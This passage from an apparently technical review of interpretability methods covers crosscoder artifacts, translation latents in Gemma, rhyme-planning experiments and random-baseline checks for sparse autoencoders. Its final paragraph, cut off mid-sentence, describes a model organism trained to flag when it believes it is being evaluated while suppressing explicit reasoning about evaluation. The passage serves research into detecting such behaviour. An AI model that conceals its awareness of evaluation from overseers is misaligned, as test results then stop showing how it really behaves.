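The study's swaps of internal activations are weaker evidence. Replacing the residual stream at the final token with one from a prompt in another frequency range made all but the smallest model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But once a model has found the answer, the residual stream at that token contains it, regardless of how the model found it. The swap therefore mainly shows that the answer has the same format for rare and common words. The circuits could also differ in ways the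 study did not examine, such as which token positions they use or which features a shared connection carries.

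## Three findings rechecked with other instruments

Interventions can also check findings that came from a dictionary. Of the three findings rechecked here, one was mostly an artifact, another shrank from 22 latents to one, and the third did not reproduce in smaller models.

### Concepts that only a chat model seems to have

Lindsey and colleagues treated a crosscoder latent without a base direction as exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues write this rule as a score for latent $j$:

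$$\Delta(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A latent with no base direction scores 1, and one whose base and chat directions are equally long scores 0.5. The 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B all scored at least 0.9.

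The L1 penalty can produce a high score in two ways. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. A latent with a coefficient of 1 rebuilds it with directions of length $c$ and $b$, at a cost of

$$(1-c)^2 + (0.3-b)^2 + \lambda(c+b).$$

The best $c$ is $1-\lambda/2$, and the best $b$ is $0.3-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, $c$ is 0.6 and $b$ is zero. The latent then scores 1, even though the base model has the concept at 30% strength. The missing part ends up in the crosscoder's error on the base model.

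The other way is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, one shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length 1, together incur the same penalty. Training can therefore settle on the pair, and each latent then looks exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1. A BatchTopK crosscoder discourages both problems, because it does not penalize length and the pair would use two of the limited number of active latents instead of one.

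To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues fitted each latent's chat direction to the base model's activations. The best multiple is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

They call this latent scaling and divide the result by the same quantity for the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the two values are 0.3/0.6 and 1/0.6, so their ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength. Repeating the fit on only the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on only the reconstruction detects decoupling.

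Minder and colleagues counted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 latents failed this test, but most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The researchers saw similar effects in L1 crosscoders from another team, in Llama 3 chat models, and in models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

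Latent scaling still relies on the coefficients of the crosscoder it is checking, and the BatchTopK crosscoder has the same architecture and training data as the L1 one. Minder and colleagues therefore added an intervention. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of a set $S$ of latents,

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the latents capture what fine-tuning changed, the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions should fall.

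With every latent included, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of a response. Minder and colleagues then tested the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The top half reduced the divergence by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a higher $\Delta$ reduced the divergence no more than those with a lower $\Delta$. But when Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. So the L1 crosscoder had captured about the same difference between the models, and the mistake was to judge exclusivity by the lengths of the directions.

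The large cluster of exclusive latents is thus an artifact of the instrument, but some latents seem specific to the chat model. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". The crosscoder cannot show whether fine-tuning created such a concept or only changed when an existing one is active. It also misses a good deal, since over full responses the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did.

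About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Minder and colleagues also tested the role of these markers without using a dictionary. They copied the chat model's whole activation at the markers and kept the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did, which is good evidence that much of what fine-tuning changed is concentrated at these tokens.

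### One translation switch among 22 candidates

Xinwei Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that a small set of SAE latents in Gemma 2 initiates translation. The latents fire at particular points in a translation request, and amplifying them improves the translation while removing them harms it. But all the instructions and source sentences were in English. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B with four combinations of languages, two of which involved translating Chinese into Japanese.

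The search applies two filters. A latent must fire strongly in more than 60% of cases at a chosen token, such as the name of the target language. Removing it must also shift the model's hidden state in a consistent direction, so that one principal component explains at least 95% of the variance. Between 42 and 83 latents passed in each setting, and 22 passed in all four.

This looks like evidence for a mechanism that works across languages. To test what the latents do, Nguyen and colleagues either doubled a latent's activation or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt. They then scored the model's translations of 862 new examples with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. They also ran the whole procedure on Gemma 3 4B, where the number of latents that passed in all four settings happened to be 22 again. The table gives the range of COMET changes across the four settings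 for some of these latents.

| Model and latent | Activation doubled | Activation set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 3986 | −1.37 to +0.10 | +0.21 to +0.77 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, no. 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |
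| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

In Gemma 2, only latent 5717 behaved like a switch. The other 21 had small effects, or effects that changed sign from one setting to another. They failed even on English-to-Chinese translation with English instructions, so the change of language does not explain the failure. The filters let through many latents that have little to do with starting a translation. The consistency filter looks especially weak, because removing a latent always subtracts some multiple of the same direction, so the immediate changes line up perfectly whatever the latent does.

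Nguyen and colleagues also single out one latent in Gemma 3, number 2456, but it is less clearly separated from the others. In their results, six other latents had effects with the expected sign in all eight tests, though mostly smaller ones. If the signs were random and independent, we would expect about 0.1 such latents among the other 21. The tests are not independent, but six is still a lot. In one setting, doubling latent 11066 helped more than doubling 2456 (+0.79 against +0.59). The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so several of these latents may be responding to the same signal at different layers.

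The two selected latents also worked well outside the original settings. Nguyen and colleagues tested 23 combinations, adding Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In all 23, doubling latent 5717 improved Gemma 2's translations, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and removing it made them worse. Doubling latent 2456 improved Gemma 3's translations in 22, and the improvement was statistically significant in 19.

Much of the benefit seems to come from getting the model to translate at all. An automatic language check flagged 35.6% of Gemma 2's normal answers to English-to-Chinese requests as not translations. Doubling latent 5717 lowered this share to 21.9%, and removing the latent raised it to 52.9%. Doubling it had no consistent effect on summarising texts or tagging names, which suggests that the latent is specific to translation. That evidence is weaker, because Gemma 2 already did very badly on some of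 these tasks.

The 21 failures in Gemma 2 do not prove that those latents are irrelevant. The search partly selects latents for firing on the name of the target language, but the interventions act only at the last token of the prompt. A latent that matters only at earlier tokens would therefore show no effect. Nguyen and colleagues also tested each latent alone, so they could have missed latents that compensate for one another.

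Latent 5717 is therefore good evidence that Gemma 2 has a direction that helps start translation in many languages. It is weaker evidence that this latent is the model's own unit, because the intervention used the same SAE that found it. A check without a dictionary would use the difference in average activation between translation requests and other prompts as the direction.

### Planning a rhyme

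In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and found that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these latents and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but only when done at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a latent for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

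In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a later word (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word (backward planning). They used single-layer transcoders to study Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the latents for that line's rhyme sound and amplified those for another sound.

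The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming. Smaller models did worse, so forward planning increases with scale. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did little to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then let the model fill it in while still steering. The model produced the new rhyme about as often in both cases.

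The attribution graphs suggest why. Near the end of the second line, latents that detect the approaching line end make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyme sound. This is closer to looking up a rhyme when needed than to writing a whole line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over a shorter span, in which a latent for "night" helps produce the phrase "in the night".

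A method without a dictionary gave a more positive result. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations for first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. When the second line had been steered toward a new rhyme, the model chose that rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme for unsteered lines. The intermediate words therefore seemed to have adapted to the new rhyme.

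The two teams disagree about backward planning even though both tested Qwen3. One possible reason is that Maar and colleagues' steering vectors carry meaning as well as sound. A vector averaged over lines ending in "light", "night" and "bright" could push the next line towards the topic of light, which would make the missing word easier to guess. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme latents also missed a fair number of them, so their steering may not have been complete enough to change the whole line.

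The choice of token also matters. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. But Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme and plan well when they blocked attention to either the newline or the last word before it, and failed only when they blocked both. The Anthropic study did not analyse activations at the last word, so Claude may also store the rhyme in more than one place.

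### The newline test in smaller models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the newline experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin divides the original finding into three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| Steering changes the rhyme at only one token | Reproduced in all seven main combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme |
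| That token is the newline before the line | Not recovered; it was the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it |
| Latents for the planned word are active at the newline | Not recovered |

Anthropic traced the latents back from a particular completion. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for the open transcoders and instead chose latents whose decoder directions point towards rhyming words. This method favours latents that make the model output a word immediately, and could miss latents that represent a word for later use.

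In the main experiment, the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word. One poem ended with "And found a hidden passage", and Jacopin tried to make Gemma 2 2B continue with "around". Steering at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. Steering at any newline had no effect. In a wider set of 444 pairs of prompts and injected latents, steering had a detectable effect in 247, and in all 247 it worked best at the last token.

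Jacopin's controls suggest that this location is not specific to rhyming. In 25 of 30 draws, random latents also raised the probability of their own preferred word most at the last token. That token affects the next word most directly, so nearly any direction has the most influence there. The size of the effect was more specific to the chosen latent in two of the models. No random latent raised the probability of its own word above 0.003, while the chosen latent reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one Qwen3 combination, the chosen latent reached 0.009, only four times the best random result. The same procedure produced no comparable effect in versions of Gemma with random or shuffled weights.

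The latents that Jacopin meant to suppress were inactive at the last token, so setting them to a negative value added something new to the activation without removing anything the model was using. This experiment therefore does not repeat the suppression in the Claude study, where the latents for the planned words were active.

Jacopin looked for a plan directly by examining every latent active at the newline. In Gemma, none pointed towards the upcoming rhyme, compared with 0.28% at control tokens in the middle of a line. In Llama, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%. An earlier version of Jacopin's code had found three rhyme latents active at the last token, but only because it gave the transcoder's encoder the residual stream after the MLP instead of before it. With the correct input, all three were exactly zero. Jacopin confirmed which input was correct by checking how well the transcoder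 reconstructed the MLP's output, a test that any study using a public dictionary could run first.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran another experiment, sampling 8,640 lines from prompts that ended at a newline, so that the model wrote the whole next line. With one of the Gemma transcoders, 703 of 720 steered lines began with "around". A typical line, "Around the town, she went about", kept the poem's original rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 to 38, but some of these ended with "around" itself. Without those, the number rose from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance.

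Jacopin also did a count limited to lines without "around". Of these, 17 had the injected rhyme before steering and none did afterwards, and Jacopin concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. This comparison is misleading because 715 unsteered lines lacked "around", but only 17 steered lines did. At the unsteered rate, the 17 steered lines should contain about 0.4 such rhymes, so finding none is unsurprising.

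The experiment shows that a latent that writes "around" mainly affects the next word, but it cannot show what would happen with a latent that represents "around" as the planned end of a line.

### Patching without a transcoder

Jacopin's last test avoids this problem by using no latents. It uses pairs of poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, which has a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's residual stream at the newline after that word, in every layer, with the one from the other poem. The model then wrote the fourth line.

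With the patch, the line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without it. If the newline fully determined the rhyme, the number should have been in the hundreds, because the model rhymes with the third line of its own prompt about 30% of the time. Jacopin found no statistically significant difference between 11 and 4 ($p=0.12$) and estimated that the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. Both calculations treat the lines as independent, but the lines come from only seven combinations of donor and recipient poem, so the uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest.

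The controls support the result. Patching a newline with its own activation changed nothing, and using a donor poem with the same rhyme had no clear effect on how often the model rhymed. With the real patch, however, the new line began with the last word of the donor's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. The newline therefore carried some information about that word, but this information hardly affected the rhyme.

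The original last word was still in the prompt, though, and later tokens could attend to it directly. Maar and colleagues found that steering works at that word in all their models. Patching it as well would not settle whether the model plans the rhyme, because replacing its activation in every layer amounts to replacing the word, and a different word leads to a different rhyme. A change in the words before the rhyme would be better evidence for planning.

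### Does effect size belong to the transcoder?

Effect sizes in the seven combinations differed by a factor of more than a million. Jacopin attributes this to the transcoder and not the model. The transcoders came from two sources, mntss and BlueLightAI:

| Model | Transcoder | Rhyme | Best probability of injected word | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss | -out | 0.482 | 9,974,880 |
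| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss | -ee | 0.853 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 latents per layer | -ation | 0.0091 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.0000045 | 157 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.0000018 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000015 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000008 | 3.8 |

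The mntss transcoders produced the two largest effects, but Jacopin ran them only on Gemma and Llama. The BlueLightAI transcoders ran only on Qwen3. Suppose the logarithm of the effect is a sum of a contribution $M$ from the model and a contribution $T$ from the transcoder family. Comparing a Gemma result with a Qwen3 result then gives

$$(M_{\text{Gemma}} - M_{\text{Qwen}}) + (T_{\text{mntss}} - T_{\text{BlueLight}}).$$

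The data determine only this sum. The whole difference could come from the transcoders, from the models or from any mixture of the two.

The best evidence for Jacopin's view comes from Qwen3 0.6B with the "-ation" rhyme. With the same model and injected word, one transcoder multiplied the word's probability by 33,860 and the other by only 5.4, so the effect size depends on more than the model. But the 33,860 also depends on which latent Jacopin injected. The same transcoder's top latent for the rhyme group multiplied the probability by only 3.5, less than the other transcoder's 5.4. Replacing it with the latent closest to the target word produced the 33,860. For the "-teen" rhyme, the broader latent worked about three times better than the word-specific one, so neither rule for choosing latents is always best.

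The ratio also depends on the model by definition, because its denominator is the word's probability without steering. Gemma's ratio is 12 times Llama's, although the injected word became more likely in Llama than in Gemma. The results support the more modest claim that effect size depends heavily on the transcoder and the chosen latent, but they do not show how much it depends on the model.

To separate these influences, a fully crossed design would need:

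- Every transcoder recipe trained on every model, with the same text, width and sparsity. The mntss transcoders use ReLU and the BlueLightAI ones JumpReLU, so each recipe would need both versions.
- Several training seeds for each combination.
- The same poems and injected words for all models, limited to poems on which all of them can rhyme.
- Many injected latents per transcoder, chosen by rules fixed in advance.
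- Edits of the same size relative to each model's activations. When Jacopin computed steering vectors by Maar and colleagues' method, their length was 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier means very different interventions.
- Absolute probabilities as well as ratios.

With four models, two recipes, two activation functions and three seeds, this would take 48 transcoders. Maar and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder for even one model of modest size takes days on an expensive GPU. A smaller first step would be to train one transcoder with the mntss recipe on Qwen3 0.6B and inject several latents. If the effects of model and recipe add up, that one transcoder is enough to separate them. Training a BlueLightAI transcoder on Gemma as well would test whether they add up.

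### Why "not recovered" is not "refuted"

Jacopin offers three possible explanations for the difference from the Claude finding, and does not claim to have refuted it. The small models may not plan, they may plan in a form that these transcoders miss, or they may choose the rhyme only when they reach it. The first and third could both be true, since a model too small to plan would have to choose the rhyme late.

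Scale is a plausible explanation, because Hanna and Ameisen's steering worked best in models with at least 8 billion parameters, much larger than any Jacopin tested. Jacopin found stronger effects in Qwen3 0.6B than in the 1.7B version, but each model had its own transcoder, so the comparison is weak evidence about scale. Missing latents are another plausible explanation, since even Anthropic's much larger transcoder revealed planned words in only about half of the poems. The patching result is evidence against any form of plan at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, but not against one at the last word. Because Claude's weights are not public, outside researchers cannot repeat the original experiment.

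The newline patch also lacks a positive control, because Jacopin did not try it on a model known to use the newline for rhyming. Gemma 2 9B would be a good choice, since Maar and colleagues could steer its rhymes at the newline. In four examples, they recovered 59 to 93% of the effect on the model's word choice by patching two attention heads. Those heads attend to both the newline and the last word before it, so patching this model at the newline would also test whether an intact last word can hide the patch's effect. If the patch changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, the result in Gemma 2 2B (11 of 1,260 lines) would be strong evidence that the smaller model doesn't rely on the newline, but if it had no effect in either model, the Gemma 2 2B result would be very weak evidence.

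## Random baselines and models with known answers

A positive control, such as the newline patch on Gemma 2 9B, shows whether an instrument can detect a known effect. A null baseline shows how often the instrument produces false positives.

### The dead salmon problem

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

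Its first example is BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some directions in the activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, and a probe classifies the reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe is a harder case because random layers still pass on information about the words, so its accuracy may really be above chance. The fair comparison is therefore with probes on random networks. If $T$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on the $b$th of $B$ random ones, then

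$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% level if none of them does as well as the trained one, since $\hat p$ is then 1/21, or 0.048.

This comparison measures how much training adds, and it changes the conclusions. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers still carry that information, because much of it is readable from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and survives random layers.

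Another experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of named places. By the end of the network, this figure fell to about 38% with random layers and rose slightly with trained ones. The later layers therefore contribute to the model's representation of geography, but most of the information the probe uses is already in the embeddings.

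### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

Random models other than Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 also get high explanation scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As another control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent vector.

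A latent's score measured how well a language model could use the latent's automatically generated explanation to tell whether highlighted tokens had activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest model, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

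One possible reason is that random weights preserve sparse structure in the text. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active properties, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which has the same sparse list $z$ and different directions. An SAE can then find latents for properties of the input even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that random MLPs can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

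The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens did separate trained networks from random ones. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$ is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models and tended to stay lower in random ones. So latents from random networks mostly detect particular tokens, which makes them easy to explain. Heap and colleagues leave open that SAEs find more in trained models, and claim only that the average explanation score can't show it.

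### Random directions and random firing patterns

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. They train three baselines on the same data as an ordinary SAE:

- **Frozen Decoder.** Each latent has a random direction that never changes, and the encoder learns when to use it. In the main comparisons, the random directions follow the covariance of real activations, so they are not completely arbitrary.
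- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change, which largely determines the inputs that activate each latent. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** Directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The causal editing test takes a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and swaps in latent values from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the target and success at leaving the rest alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active:

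| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline scores are from the best baseline on each measure, which is the Frozen Decoder for probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for the other two. No single baseline does this well on all three. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

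The baselines also randomise different parts of the SAE, and the trained SAE usually outperforms the baseline that fits the claim being tested. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the Frozen Decoder can still learn, so the Frozen Encoder is the stricter baseline for both. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its single-latent probes did significantly worse than the trained SAE's in five of the six combinations of layer and SAE type. Editing writes decoder directions into the model, so the Frozen Decoder is the relevant baseline, and it scored 0.554 against the trained SAE's 0.720.

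The Soft-Frozen Decoder is a weak null because it leaves a lot of room for learning. A latent can have the direction $0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$, where $r$ is its random start and $f$ is a perpendicular feature direction. Its similarity with the feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start will essentially never lie within 0.8 of a given feature, but this doesn't prevent a latent from moving a long way towards one. Their tighter version is more convincing because it sets the limit at 0.95, which caps a latent's similarity with a perpendicular feature at about 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.681.

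Editing scores also have a high floor, because an edit that does nothing never changes the target and always preserves the rest, so it should score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. The baselines match the SAE there because the test hardly distinguishes any of them from no edit.

The results show that raw scores are misleading. Choosing the best of 73,728 latents with random encoder weights gives a probing accuracy of 0.638, while guessing would give 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.721, so only the 0.083 above the random-encoder score is evidence of learned firing patterns.

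How much a trained SAE outperforms a random one also depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) finds matching items, such as formal mathematical statements, by comparing their active latents. The random dictionary had 131,072 latents and the same sparsity as the SAE. The SAE did significantly better than the random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations.

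### Stable latents that matter no more than others

Seed stability is a different kind of evidence, but it also needs a null when the claim is that the network uses a concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) tests this on a small MLP that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices, for a fund tracking the US stock market. In an SAE on this network, five families of concepts reappeared across seeds: moneyness (how an option's strike price compares with the current price), the price level, interest rates, and the earlier skew and curvature of the volatility curve.

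The study then patched single latents and compared the effects with those of randomly chosen latents from the same dictionary. Moneyness latents had 4.49 times the effect of their random baseline. Latents from the other four families had no more effect than random ones, although probes could decode earlier skew, earlier curvature and the price level from the SAE's latents.

This is good evidence that stability across seeds does not show that the network uses a concept, but weaker evidence that the network ignores the other four concepts. Random latents in a trained dictionary also have effects, so a concept can matter and still have only an average effect. Earlier skew may matter in combination with moneyness, since patching both together had a larger interaction than patching random pairs did ($p=0.030$). But five families form ten pairs, so one result at this level is modest evidence unless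 the researchers chose the pair beforehand.

### Matching the null to the claim

| Null baseline | What it keeps | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, as in a control task | Network and activations | The probe has not simply memorised the labels |
| Network with all weights random | Architecture and text | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random layers after trained embeddings | Architecture, text and embeddings | Later layers add to what the embeddings contain |
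| Randomly rotated activations | Everything a linear probe can read | Individual neurons are meaningful units |
| SAE with a random encoder | Network and decoder training | The SAE learned when each latent should fire |
| SAE with a random decoder | Network and encoder training | The SAE learned each latent's direction |
| Random latents from the same dictionary | Network and dictionary | The chosen latent has an unusually large effect |

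A null that doesn't match the claim being tested can make the claim look stronger or weaker than it is. For example, rotating the activations cannot test whether a property is present in them. If $w$ is a linear probe's weight vector, $h$ is an activation vector and $Q$ is a rotation, then $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$, so a linear probe can do exactly as well on the rotated activations. The same rotation mixes the activations of different neurons, so it is a useful null for a claim about neurons.

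Beating a random baseline also doesn't show which of two explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce every output, and both would beat a random network. Each is incomplete, though, because when the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output, and only the circuit with both units predicts both effects.

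### Recovering planted features

Researchers can test SAEs against a known answer by generating activations from features they choose. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others.

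| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. The other three found almost only the most common features. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct a good deal without the rest. The rarest features occur about once in 300,000 inputs.

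They suggest that TopK does better because its fixed number of active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK also came first on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso whose planted features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 100 active, TopK's latents had an average best similarity of 0.825 with the true features, compared with 0.375 to 0.499 for the other types.

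Researchers can also use known answers to test metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The audit includes 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data, three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from the true features. Two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The audit also varied the evaluation's random seed while keeping the SAE fixed, because a small difference between a trained SAE and a random baseline may be only noise from the seed.

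### A language model with sparse neurons

A drawback of planted features is that no network computed them. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this with a five-layer language model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained on simple children's stories. In each MLP, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons can pass on their values. Its output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, called value vectors, and the researchers can check whether a dictionary finds them.

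They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For each true value vector, they found the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder's output directions and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions. The best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24 with a given vector, so the SAE's directions are clearly closer to the true units than random ones, but still far from matching them.

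The test should suit the SAE in one respect, because the outputs it receives as input are sparse non-negative sums of fixed directions. But it also suits the transcoder, which has the same two-layer form as the MLP it imitates. The researchers therefore varied the number of active latents and tried BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, with three seeds each. The transcoder's similarity was at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every case. These changes alter the selection rule but keep the shared two-layer form, so they only partly address the objection that the test favors the transcoder.

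A transcoder also has an easier target here than in an ordinary MLP, where far more neurons are active at once. The result supports using transcoders to find an MLP's own units when those units are sparse. It fits the finding that transcoder latents in ordinary models recur most reliably when they match a neuron.

### A model that marks its own evaluation awareness

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built one from Qwen3.5-27B to study whether a model recognises a prompt as a test without mentioning it. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training then suppressed explicit reasoning about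 evaluation and the sign.

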